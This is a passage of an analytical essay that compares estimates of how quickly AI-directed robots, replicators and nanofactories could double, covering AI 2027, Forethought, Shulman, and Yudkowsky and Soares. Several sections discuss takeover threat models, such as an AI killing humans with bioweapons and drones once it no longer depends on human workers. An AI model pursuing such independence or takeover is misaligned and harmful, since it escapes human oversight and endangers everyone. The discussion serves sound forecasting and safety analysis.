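At the fast end, Kokotajlo's team imagined a new, indigestible kind of algae that doubled twice a day and covered the oceans in two months. Other engineered species would eat the algae and turn it into useful products, which floating factories would use to make rockets and more factories. If only the doubling rate matters, two months is more than enough, since a single cell a hundredth of a millimetre wide would need about 82 doublings, or 41 days, to cover 360 million square kilometres. The greater difficulty is nutrients. Shulman pointed out in his 2024 interview that most of the ocean is effectively a desert because nutrients sink out of reach. Algae could not keep doubling there unless something brought the nutrients back up. He suggested using pumps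 and floating platforms, in which case the growth would depend on how fast industry could build pumps.

The team acknowledged how speculative this was, comparing it to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory would take to produce its own weight in cars. Their remaining argument was that economic growth has sped up by several orders of magnitude over human history, and they thought it plausible that it would do so again after superintelligence.

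### The robots in the scenario and the takeover

*AI 2027* bases its robot numbers on the car industry. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts buying car factories in February 2028. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so *AI 2027* estimates that a tenth of US car factories could make 100,000 robots a month after conversion. That is one robot for each car, compared with Shulman's figure of seventeen. *AI 2027* projects that output of all kinds of new robot, including immobile factory equipment, will reach a million a month by mid-2028 in the slowdown ending and by the end of 2028 in the race ending.

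The team assumed that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times faster than the combatants did in the Second World War. They supported this with a remark by Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, that Elon Musk had built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They took the remark "with a massive grain of salt" and wrote that they would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

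None of these figures depends on a comparison with an organism. The team described its story as speeding up economic growth by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which shortens the doubling time from 20 years to about seven and a half months. That is close to the car-factory estimate and more than ten times as long as a three-week doubling time.

The last part of AI 2027's race ending is harder to derive from factory data. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its special economic zones and "large parts of the ocean", and over the next few months it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. If production starts at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every year, the zones would make only about 32 million more robots by mid-2030, or about 46 million with a doubling time of seven and a half months. Car makers already build more machines than that each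 year. Solar panels and buildings would cover far more ground than the robots themselves, but growth would probably still have to speed up a great deal after 2028 to fill so much of the planet. AI 2027 gives no doubling time for those years, but this is the part of the ending most likely to depend on biological rates.

The takeover does not depend on such rapid growth. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons in major cities and uses drones to kill survivors, but the scenario describes an overt coup as already plausible in late 2027, before the robot economy exists. At that stage people could probably still have shut the AI down. Slower industrial growth would, however, have kept the AI dependent on human workers for longer. The growth rate alone also has little effect on the outcome, since robot production reaches a million a month sooner in the ending where humanity survives.

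Shulman's account of takeover also puts less weight on early robot production. In the second part of the 2023 interview, published by Dwarkesh Podcast, he stressed cyber attacks. He argued that by the time AI is using robots to shoot people, it must already have done many things its overseers should have prevented. Fast replication mattered more to him in competition between countries. In 2024 he said that if one state's machines doubled twelve times in a year, the monthly rate he had derived from industrial technology, the state would have 4,096 times as many by the time a rival a year behind caught up technologically. By then it could have claimed most of the unclaimed resources on Earth and in nearby space.

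### Criticism of the factory estimates and later statements

Critics have mainly questioned how fast factories could switch to making robots. A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, which uses the same mass-for-mass conversion as Shulman, objected that people would still want cars and that a robot has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. The author replied that half the factories could still make 500 million robots a year, and that the estimate was only meant to be right to within an order of magnitude. The author added that lighter parts might make conversion easier, but that someone should check whether there would be enough lithium for the batteries.

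Others think that robots would be easier to make than cars. According to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, robots and cars use broadly similar parts, including metal, motors, batteries and electronics. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online discussion of how soon robots could make up much of the workforce, noted that robots do not need the giant presses that cast car bodies. The commenter argued that since hobbyists can build good mechanical hands, robot hands could make more robot hands without new heavy machinery. This would help with assembly, but the hobbyists buy their motors and electronics.

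Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* examines those supplies. Most components would not limit production, but the supply of precision gearboxes for robot joints currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, about thirty times present output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. A million robots a month would be 24 times the current limit if all of them were humanoid, but in *AI 2027* not all of them are. Production of all types of robots now doubles about every three years, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The scenario's monthly figures therefore depend heavily on how quickly AI could build or convert factories for parts as well as for finished robots.

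A sceptical speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, expected this to take much longer. The speaker estimated that going from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion cost-effective robots would take 10 to 20 years, citing the time Waymo has needed to expand its driverless taxi service. Companies have to build factories and get permission from regulators. *AI 2027* removes the regulatory delay by having both governments waive the rules in special zones. Shulman made a similar argument when Wiblin doubted that anyone would allow thousands of new nuclear power stations. He said that places such as the United Arab Emirates would gain so much from permitting construction that some would allow it, and their rivals would then feel pressure to follow.

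*Thoughts on AI 2027* questions the shape of the robots instead, predicting that most will look quite unlike people, perhaps with long arms or wheeled feet. Counts of humanoids would therefore be a poor measure of industrial growth. The paper also notes that billions of human-shaped workers who can follow instructions already exist, which fits Shulman's expectation that people would do much of the early manual work.

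In a later interview summarised by Rodriguez, Kokotajlo again described converting all car factories to robot production, as industry was converted in wartime, and expected superintelligent AI to create a robot economy in months. A commenter on Forethought's note, apparently one of the *AI 2027* team, thought the note's forecast was similar to the scenario's but perhaps two to four times slower. That difference is small compared with the range of the biological figures, in which algae double about forty times faster than an insect population that takes three weeks.

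In 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo from that July, describe the aim as about a decade of slower and more transparent development. Even so, the plan involves "economic growth roughly doubling every year", according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The phrase could mean that output doubles annually, which would match the robot economy of *AI 2027*. If it means that the growth rate doubles, an economy that grew by 3 per cent in the first year would grow by 96 per cent in the sixth, nearly doubling its output that year.

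## Forethought: fruit flies and rats as the speed limit for robots

Shulman and Kokotajlo's team mentioned organisms to suggest that growth might eventually exceed their factory estimates. In May 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought used fruit flies and rats to estimate the top speed of that growth. They published *The Industrial Explosion* to invite feedback and warned that they were less confident in its methods and conclusions.

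They expect an industrial explosion to pass through three stages. First, AI directs human workers through phones and other sensors, and physical output rises about tenfold. They get this figure by multiplying a doubling from better workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office staff who move to manual jobs. Robots then replace the workers, and the robot factories copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build a wide range of structures and could double in days or weeks. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling times. They now call the last stage "atomically precise manufacturing", which Drexler designed his assemblers to do.

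### Why flies and not bacteria

Davidson and Hadshar argue that ordinary factories will eventually reach a limit on how fast they can build things, but that smaller things are faster to build. Bacteria reproduce faster than large organisms, and a small object has more surface area for its volume, so it can absorb more material per kilogram. Engineers would therefore keep shrinking their machines.

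A tiny replicator that made only more of itself would be of little use. To be useful, it would have to make machines that make other machines, and so on up to everything in a modern economy. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that replicators could have something like instincts, which at some point switch them from copying themselves to building more complex machines, or that they could take instructions from AI.

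Because of this requirement, Forethought sets bacteria aside as perhaps too simple to work up to complex machines. It chooses the fruit fly as the fastest-reproducing organism with a brain, since a brain lets an animal adjust its behaviour to what it senses. The estimate assumes a temperature of 29 °C, seven days from egg to adult and 100 eggs a day from each female. Two flies would become 202 adults in eight days, which is 6.7 doublings, or one every 1.2 days. This calculation uses the highest laying rate on record and assumes that every egg survives. The measured rate for laboratory flies at 25 °C gives a doubling time of about 2.5 days, so Forethought is right that fruit flies can double in days, but its estimate is about twice as fast as real flies.

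Flies are weak and not very clever, so Davidson and Hadshar add a more conservative example, the rat, whose population doubles in about six weeks in good conditions. They conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could double.

This result depends heavily on counting only replicators with brains, since the fastest bacterium doubles in about ten minutes, some 360 times faster than the fly. But if AI sends the instructions, a replicator needs a way to receive and act on them, which is different from having a brain. Forethought concedes in a footnote that flies can't do this, for much the same reason Shulman gave, because no one can program a fly's brain.

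Rats also fail the test that Davidson and Hadshar set, because they can't rebuild an economy either. Humans are the only animals that have ever built one, and their population takes at least 17 years to double. Shulman's point about copied software explains part of that delay. Still, choosing rats over flies out of caution doesn't justify stopping at rats.

### Upper bound or lower bound

A commenter on Forethought's note expected it to say "lower bound" where it says "upper bound". The commenter argued that evolution need not have found the fastest possible doubling time, just as a cheetah's speed doesn't limit the speed of a machine. If biological populations can already double in days, a superintelligence could probably achieve a shorter doubling time.

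One of the authors agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but rejected "lower bound" too. He replied that doubling quickly is not enough, because the replicator must also be able to make the robots that make everything else, and it is unclear whether a fly could. He now regarded the figure as an estimate of the top speed that could be too low or too high. Engineers might design machines that double faster than flies, or the need to make everything might make their machines much slower.

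This weakens the claim more than a one-word change would suggest, because an estimate that could be too high or too low is not a bound, and the note gives no range for the error.

The same commenter thought the growth forecast throughout the note was too slow. The author replied that some of the note's assumptions also make growth look too fast. Its calculations assume that all output is invested, but today only about 20 per cent is. If people went on consuming the other 80 per cent, he said, robot doublings would take five times as long, so a one-year doubling time would become five years.

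Other readers asked why a superintelligence would bother with large robots. One suspected that it could develop nanotechnology in one laboratory in a few days, which would make most of the analysis irrelevant. Another proposed growing large robots from masses of fly-sized organisms. The author granted some chance that industry would skip the robot stage and go straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology. But he said the note assumes plenty of AI labour at the level of top humans and nothing stronger, so a superintelligence that develops nanotechnology in days is a different scenario.

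### The starting estimate of one year

The doubling times of fruit flies and rats are meant to indicate how fast robot growth eventually gets. To show that robots could reach that speed, Davidson and Hadshar need a starting doubling time, which they estimate in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and cheap AI labour.

The first compares what factories cost with what they produce. In 2022 US manufacturing added 2.6 trillion dollars of value using physical capital worth 5.4 trillion. (The note prints both amounts in billions, which must be a slip.) Its table also defines the doubling time as value added divided by capital, which is upside down and would give about half a year. The text uses the correct ratio:

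$$\frac{\text{capital}}{\text{value added per year}} = \frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}.$$

Forethought takes this payback time of about two years as the doubling time, although with continuous reinvestment the stock would double in about 17 months. Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and robots would have a cost too, but they expect running factories day and night to more than make up for this. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, to a year or less.

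Both adjustments are open to doubt. A commenter pointed out that metal and chemical plants already run around the clock, and cited an AI model's estimate that factories for finished goods run about 100 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so those factories could gain at most about 70 per cent by running nonstop, and the metal and chemical plants almost nothing. The author says the note assumes nothing above top human ability, but the appendix attributes the larger gain, from AI management, to "superhumanly smart and motivated AIs".

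The second method calculates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar consider this too simple, partly because an industry that doubles every year can't spread the cost of a factory over ten years, as Shulman also pointed out. Building a factory in weeks instead of a year or two would also carry heavy penalties, if it were possible at all.

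Forethought argues that these problems fade at a doubling time of around two years, because the robots would by then have produced six times as much value as in five months, against a fivefold rise in factory costs. Twenty-four months is actually only 4.8 times as long as five, but the error matters little because factories are only part of a robot's cost and the rest would not rise fivefold. Starting from one to two years, Forethought halves the estimate again, assuming that half of today's construction cost pays for human thinking, which brings it back to about a year or less. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first.

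The note's main text puts the first doublings "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends on "a few years", right after listing reasons to expect the shorter end of the range. A later calculation by the physicist Damon Binder, which he discusses in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, gives roughly one year, which supports the main text.

### From one year to less than a second

If robots became twice as easy to make, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar predict how soon that would happen from experience curves, in which unit cost falls by a steady fraction with each doubling of cumulative production. They found no reliable curve for robots, so they collected figures for other sectors. Halving costs takes 1 to 2.5 doublings of cumulative production in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy, and 3 in the economy as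 a whole. They settle on 1 to 5 for robots.

They also consider how far production could grow on Earth, and they expect energy to limit it before materials do. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about $2 \times 10^{17}$ watts. If 5 per cent of it powered robots that used 100 watts each, about as much as a human body, the Earth could support $10^{14}$ of them, or roughly 12,000 for every living person. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so the number could grow a billionfold.

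Their method amounts to a simple formula. If the stock grows from $N_0$ to $N$, and $n$ doublings of production halve the cost, the doubling time falls from $T_0$ to

$$T = T_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-1/n}.$$

With $N/N_0 = 10^9$, it gives the following results.

| Doublings needed to halve cost | Doubling time starting from one year | Starting from three years | Forethought's result |
|---|---|---|---|
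| 5 | 5.8 days | 17 days | "A few days" |
| 3 | 8.8 hours | 26 hours | "A few hours" |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 0.09 seconds | "Less than a second" |

The main text reports these results as a doubling time of less than a day, which leaves out the slowest case. A first doubling of three years instead of one only triples the final doubling time, though the slow early doublings would take up most of the calendar time. The slope of the curve matters far more, since the final doubling time differs by a factor of about 16 million between the five-doubling and one-doubling cases.

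The last row is impossible. Light travels only about 9,500 kilometres in 0.03 seconds, less than the diameter of the Earth, so even an order could not cross the planet before the robots had doubled. The lowest minimum that Mehta and Kondev calculated for a chemical replicator was ten seconds. The formula contains no physical limit, so a big enough increase in production will push the doubling time below any figure. The other two rows have the same flaw, and their results just happen to look more reasonable. The calculation therefore can't confirm the biological figure. At most, it suggests that robots would have enough room on Earth to reach a fly's doubling time if nothing else stopped them.

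Real experience curves level off, as one of the authors and a commenter agreed under Forethought's note. The commenter imagined ten-year-olds building robots with their parents' money, and the author thought the children would stop improving early, perhaps before they had a working robot. The author guessed that costs flatten out as an industry nears the limits of its current technology, and fall again only when research produces a new one. The commenter added that firewood probably cost about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, even as people gathered vastly more of it.

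The commenter expected superintelligence to change the slope, because it would learn faster and so need fewer doublings to halve a cost. The author thought the effect would come only once. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, industry would reach a one-month doubling time with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, and then continue along the same curve.

The figures behind the curves are also weaker than the note's table suggests. The figure of 1 for robots comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that published no raw data. A commenter questioned the figure of 0.2 for computer chips, which would mean that each doubling of production cut costs by 97 per cent, when the usual estimate is 20 to 30 per cent. A footnote explains most of the gap: the 0.2 comes from a study that counted doublings of research spending, not of units produced. So does the figure of 3 for the whole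 economy, on which the middle row rests. Davidson and Hadshar therefore have to assume that total research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. That may hold for the first few doublings, but it is a strong assumption for thirty.

### Energy, materials and other machines

The energy budget conflicts with the doubling times it is supposed to allow. A commenter on the note estimated that producing industrial machinery takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram. At that rate, a 70-kilogram robot takes 7 billion joules to build. At the Earth's full capacity each robot has 100 watts, so building a copy would take 2.2 years even if the robot used all of that power. With all the sunlight that reaches the planet, twenty times the budget, it would take about 40 days. Doublings every few hours would therefore have to happen while there were far fewer robots, and so before the experience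 curve had had its full effect, or with machines that took far less energy to make. Forethought recognises in a footnote that growth must slow as matter and energy run short, and that industry would have less time to accelerate if it started closer to the Earth's capacity.

Davidson and Hadshar give more prominence to a different caveat, that their calculation covers robots but not the factories, machines and infrastructure robots need. If one of these had a less favourable experience curve and nothing could replace it, it would hold back the rest.

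That problem would arise even if every curve had the same slope. Total production of humanoid robots can still grow by nine orders of magnitude because people have made so few, but they have already made enormous amounts of steel and concrete. A hundred trillion robots of 70 kilograms would weigh 7 trillion tonnes, while everything humans have built so far weighs about 1.1 trillion, according to the same commenter. Even if the supporting factories weighed ten times as much as the robots, total production by weight would grow only about 70-fold. If costs halve with every three doublings of total production, materials would then cost about a quarter as much, which would shorten a one-year doubling time to three months. To reach a doubling time of days, industry would have to stop using most of its present materials or find a much better way of making them.

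### Whether small size explains fast growth

The commenter who supplied the energy figure also wrote the thread's longest objection, which disputed the claim that smaller machines copy themselves faster. The commenter said most organisms reproduce quickly because their food is ready-made, and compared an animal to a factory that could pick up finished components left by an ancient civilisation. Building a kilogram of animal this way takes only about 1 megajoule, a hundredth of the figure for machinery.

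The arithmetic supports this fairly well. The commenter estimated that industrial equipment handles between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, it would need between four months and three years to process enough energy to replace itself. The commenter gave the range as several months to a year, which fits only the more powerful equipment. At 1 megajoule per kilogram, the same equipment would need between one and twelve days, which is roughly a fly's doubling time, without being made any smaller.

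On this account, large animals grow slowly mainly because they spend most of their energy on staying alive. The commenter's first version also held that the metabolic rates per kilogram of a hummingbird and an elephant are within a factor of ten of each other. One of the authors replied that the difference is about a hundredfold. Under Kleiber's law, an animal's metabolic rate per kilogram is inversely proportional to the fourth root of its mass. For a four-gram bird and a four-tonne elephant, the law alone gives about a thirtyfold difference. The commenter accepted that the example was weak and blamed part of the error on machine translation.

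Kleiber's law allows a rough estimate of how much size matters. Suppose doubling times lengthen with the fourth root of body mass. If a one-milligram fly doubles in 2.5 days, a 300-gram rat should take about eight weeks, which is not far from Forethought's six. A 70-kilogram animal on the same trend would take between five and eight months. This is a crude extrapolation, and people are much slower. Even so, it means that small size justifies a doubling time of days only for small machines. For machines as big as a person, the trend among animals points to a doubling time not much shorter than the one-year starting estimate.

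The author also replied that plant cells make their own food and still replicate in hours or days, citing duckweed. The commenter answered that duckweed takes its carbon and minerals from air and water, where they are easy to collect, and has no stem or wood to maintain. An industry has to extract most of its elements from solid rock, which takes far more energy. Very small machines could live on plants and animals for a while, but would run out after consuming about a trillion tonnes of them.

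Small machines also lose their advantage in bulk. A single cell in water loses heat and takes in food across its whole surface, but cells packed into a heap block one another, and the heap exchanges heat only through its outside. The commenter noted that some products have to be large anyway. A radiation shield must be centimetres thick, and a computer able to run advanced AI can't be microscopic. Forethought did not answer these points in the thread.

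Another reader objected that mines, rather than robots, would limit how fast industry grows. Finding a deposit and proving that it is worth mining usually takes more than ten years, followed by 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction. The author suspected that bureaucracy accounts for some of this, and pointed out that growth need not be slow just because each mine takes years to open. If robots doubled every year and a mine took three years to build, industry could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before.

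That works for yearly doublings, because planners could prepare for an eightfold expansion in three years, but it fails at the speeds taken from flies and rats. With weekly doublings, industry would double 156 times in three years, and each round of mines would have to supply an industry about $10^{47}$ times larger than the one that started digging. Mines would have to open within weeks, or the small machines would have to get their materials without mines.

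## Yudkowsky and Soares: algae as proof that tiny solar-powered factories exist

Forethought set microbes aside because they seemed too simple to rebuild an economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use microbes as their main evidence that self-copying factories can be microscopic. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) argues that an AI much smarter than people would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. They make the argument from algae in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement.

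### Algae and ribosomes

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it sounds fantastical for an AI to build microscopic factories that copy themselves using sunlight. They reply that algae already are such factories, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide and able to double in less than a day. In a note, they give doubling times of 10 to 20 hours for many strains and just over two hours for a recently developed one. The faster time is close to what Yu and colleagues measured for their cyanobacterium.

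The rest of the argument concerns ribosomes, which follow RNA instructions to make the chains that fold into proteins. Yudkowsky and Soares call the ribosome a universal factory, at least for the building blocks of life, because nearly the same device builds bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines. Some of the proteins are enzymes that assemble other materials, which is how animals make bone and plants make wood. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that microscopic factories could follow instructions to build "just about any machine".

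This partly answers Forethought's problem with fly brains, because people can program which proteins a ribosome makes. Drug companies have relied on this since the early 1980s, when they began selling human insulin made by *E. coli* carrying the human gene. So the existence proof covers a self-copying factory that makes a foreign product to order.

The algae example does not prove that tiny factories can make "just about any machine". Everything ribosomes have made so far is either a protein or something that enzymes can assemble in water, which excludes computer chips. The speed and the variety also come from different organisms. Algae double within a day but make little except more algae, while porcupines grow bones and brains but usually bear one young a year. Both have much the same ribosomes, so a universal assembler does not guarantee fast copying.

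### Why an AI would need factories of its own

Yudkowsky explained the role of algae in his takeover argument in the comments on *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, a 2023 post. He wrote that an AI would need its own manufacturing before it made sense to kill the people who keep its computers running. If it could repurpose algae to build enough computers to run on, it would need human industry only until the new factories had grown.

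Ajeya Cotra makes a similar point in the Asterisk debate. She defines self-sufficient AI as AI that could maintain and expand itself if every human died, and she thinks AI would have to be self-sufficient before it could cause full extinction. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She describes two routes to self-sufficiency, one through ordinary robots and one through superintelligence that invents microscopic replicators. Considering both routes, she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

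One gram of working replicators would become about a million tonnes after 40 doublings, which would take 40 days at one doubling a day and less than two days at one an hour. An AI might need years to invent the replicator, so the timing of a takeover by this route depends far more on how long the invention takes than on the doubling time.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book, and the takeover story in its second part doesn't use it. They think a superintelligence could win with a much smaller advantage. But an AI without microscopic factories would still have to replace human workers with robots or keep some people working for it. The relevant doubling time would then be that of robot factories, which Shulman and Forethought put at months to a year, at least at first.

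### Whether machines could outdo algae

Yudkowsky and Soares treat biology as a lower bound on what technology can achieve. They expect engineers to do much better because natural selection is a limited design process. A mutation that improves reproduction by 3 per cent, which is a large benefit, takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. (They give 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but their formula gives 921. The larger figure would be right for a benefit of 1 per cent.) Evolution also has to proceed by small steps that each help on their own. Yudkowsky notes that a wheel and a bearing are useless without each other, and he and Soares count only three cases in which evolution produced a freely rotating wheel, all of them molecular.

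One of their main examples is a giraffe nerve that runs down the whole neck and back up to the throat. Such examples are weak evidence about how fast microbes grow. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes goes through 768 generations in 11 days, and when food is plentiful, selection directly rewards faster division. Evolution has therefore had far more opportunity to improve a microbe's doubling time than a giraffe's nerves. Microbes may still fall short of the physical limit because, as England pointed out, they have to do more than replicate.

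Human technology has beaten biology in other respects. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds at more than ten times the speed, and that transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. Lee also compares aircraft with birds in Asterisk, but argues that engineers are nowhere near building an actual bird, which flies on very little energy and can land on a branch. Engineers also have yet to build a machine that copies itself from raw materials, so there is no engineered doubling time to compare with that of algae.

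Even the theoretical designs offer only a modest gain in speed. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Drexler's *Nanosystems* for tiny factories that double every hour, which is about half the doubling time of the fastest cyanobacterium. They acknowledge that some organisms double in less than an hour, but stress that Drexler chose cautious assumptions, so a better design might be quicker.

Yudkowsky and Soares also write that such factories could live on sunlight and air, but the usual nanofactory designs need richer inputs. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a nanofactory would take in simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or acetylene, and would need electricity and cooling. The difference is like that between bacteria in rich broth and bacteria that have to make their own amino acids. Air contains only about 0.2 grams of carbon per cubic metre, so a kilogram of carbon-based machines that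 doubled every hour would need all the carbon from some 5,000 cubic metres of air in the first hour. Other elements may be scarcer still. *Grey goo is unlikely* notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. Binder also thinks, for his own reasons, that algae could not power an economy.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite a paper by Freitas on growth at a planetary scale, which calculated that replicators living on air and sunlight could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in under three days. In a footnote, they say that his assumptions err in different directions, so the figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound. They suggest that the true minimum time might be three hours or thirty days, but almost certainly not three years.

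Much of the supplement's case for better machines concerns strength. Yudkowsky has often said that proteins are held together by "static cling", by which he means forces far weaker than the covalent bonds in diamond. Critics objected that covalent bonds hold every protein chain together. He replied under *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* that a material is only as strong as its weakest links, which in flesh are the weak forces between and within folded chains.

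A physicist in the same discussion estimated that the best possible carbon composite would beat bone, tooth and spider silk by less than a factor of ten, far less than the difference in bond strength suggests. Another commenter found that ordinary diamond absorbs no more energy before breaking than bone does, though some engineered diamond absorbs much more. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not expected diamond to be so brittle. Better materials seem possible, but with a smaller advantage than he implied. Stronger machines would also not necessarily copy themselves faster, and strong bonds make it harder for a machine to release a part.

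### The search for "diamondoid bacteria"

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), an investigation by a pseudonymous computational physicist, centers on that difficulty. Yudkowsky used "diamondoid bacteria" to mean solar-powered replicators made of diamond-like material. The physicist found no scientific papers that used the phrase, but did find a real field behind it, diamondoid mechanosynthesis, in which researchers try to build diamond-like structures by pushing molecules into place.

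The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Merkle, had planned to reach large-scale parallel assembly by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication it listed was theoretical or computational. One simulated a tool that would deposit two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, a tool can hold its cargo only by bonding to it. The post compares the task to laying bricks by gluing a hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping the hand away.

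In the simulation, a tool tipped with germanium failed four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. A later and more advanced simulation found that the germanium tool always worked. The physicist doubted that result, and no one could check it. The collaboration's only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images. It then switched to silicon and had more success moving atoms by mechanical force.

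The post concludes that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Moriarty also thought the field was a very long way from Yudkowsky's scenario. He said no one had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a microscope tip, and that picking up and dropping atoms reliably was much harder than sliding them around.

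Later experiments have made part of this outdated. With their carbon placements in 2026, Cowie and colleagues completed a step that researchers had been unable to achieve three years earlier, though they used silicon rather than diamond. The 60-year estimate now looks less secure, but most of the stages it covered have not yet been achieved.

Forecasts in the other direction have done worse. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", according to titotal, who quotes the passage. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) says he claimed it would destroy humanity by then, but the quoted passage is only about its arrival. The review adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The old forecast is also about human researchers, whereas the book is about superintelligence. Still, the forecast shows that Yudkowsky once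 badly underestimated how hard the engineering was, and that judgement also matters for estimating how long a superintelligence would take.

Readers of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, another copy of the investigation, argued over whether the failure of this one design should make anyone less worried about AI. One commenter imagined a passenger who insists for years that the ship's boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The commenter thought she could still be right, but that her listeners should trust her a little less. Another replied that the passenger was really predicting a clever saboteur, and that blowing up the boilers was only one example of what he might do.

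A superintelligence could choose among many designs, so losing one barely changes the chance that some design would work. But the proponents picked this example because it seemed well understood, and it ran into trouble at the first experimental step, which is a reason to expect the other designs to take longer than they appear to on paper.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a better example in a 1959 forecast by the physicist Richard Feynman. He argued that engineers could store a bit of information in about 100 atoms, knowing that DNA already used about 50. They present his forecast as a success for reasoning from biology, and storage did shrink enormously. Yet by their own figures, if the storage element of a modern memory card is a cube, the card stores data about 6,000 times less densely than Feynman estimated was possible. He was right to infer from DNA that such density was possible, but a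 well-funded industry did not reach it in sixty years.

### How much a superintelligence would need to test

Kokotajlo replied to titotal that the question was whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory in a few years, not how much progress humans had made. Both writers presented their answers as guesses.

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying diamondoid factory possible? | About 80% | 0–10% |
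| Is a replicator better than existing life possible in any material? | 95% | Above 95% |
| Would a million superintelligences build one within a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |

Kokotajlo and titotal agreed almost completely that something better than bacteria is possible, although Kokotajlo meant dramatically better and titotal had "no idea" how much better. Kokotajlo thought there was only about a 5 per cent chance that the eventual machine would be diamondoid, because an adequate material would probably be much easier to develop. Another commenter pointed out that diamond-like parts appeal to designers because they are stiff enough to work with atomic precision. Softer parts would jostle about, fail at random and need constant repair, much as the parts of cells do. With such parts, an organism's doubling time would be a better guide to how fast the machines could copy themselves,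 but there would be less reason to expect them to outdo organisms.

The main disagreement was over how quickly an AI could run experiments. According to titotal, an AI that relied on people in a laboratory would work at human speed, and people would first have to build any automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that people would not have to slow the work much if the AI did all the thinking and they only carried out its instructions. He thought that superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants" could build an automated laboratory in a year or two. In reply, titotal asked why an AI with that much control over people would need nanotechnology. A possible answer, based on Yudkowsky's argument, is that such an AI would still depend on its human workers.

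The two also disagreed about whether a million cooperating superintelligences were likely. Kokotajlo expected them by 2030, while titotal cited Cotra's estimate of a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036. That estimate is out of date. Cotra has since said in Asterisk that even self-sufficient AI, a later milestone, is more likely than not within ten years.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* (If Anyone Builds It) that thinking a thousand times faster would not produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same.

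Yudkowsky and Soares argue that thought can replace much testing. A better thinker might find the answer in old data, devise a quicker test, or run many rough tests in parallel and untangle the results. It could also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. They compare software engineers, who test constantly because testing is quick and easy, with designers of space probes, who can't test that way and so get far more right in advance.

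Their historical examples support part of this. Astronomers first tested general relativity on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers already had good reason to believe it, since it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. In that case the old data did contain the answer. But physicists could calculate Mercury's orbit accurately from the theory, whereas they cannot solve the quantum equations exactly for a large molecular machine. The two simulations of the germanium tool show how far approximations can disagree. The theoretical work also did not reveal how hard it would be to get a clear image of a diamond surface.

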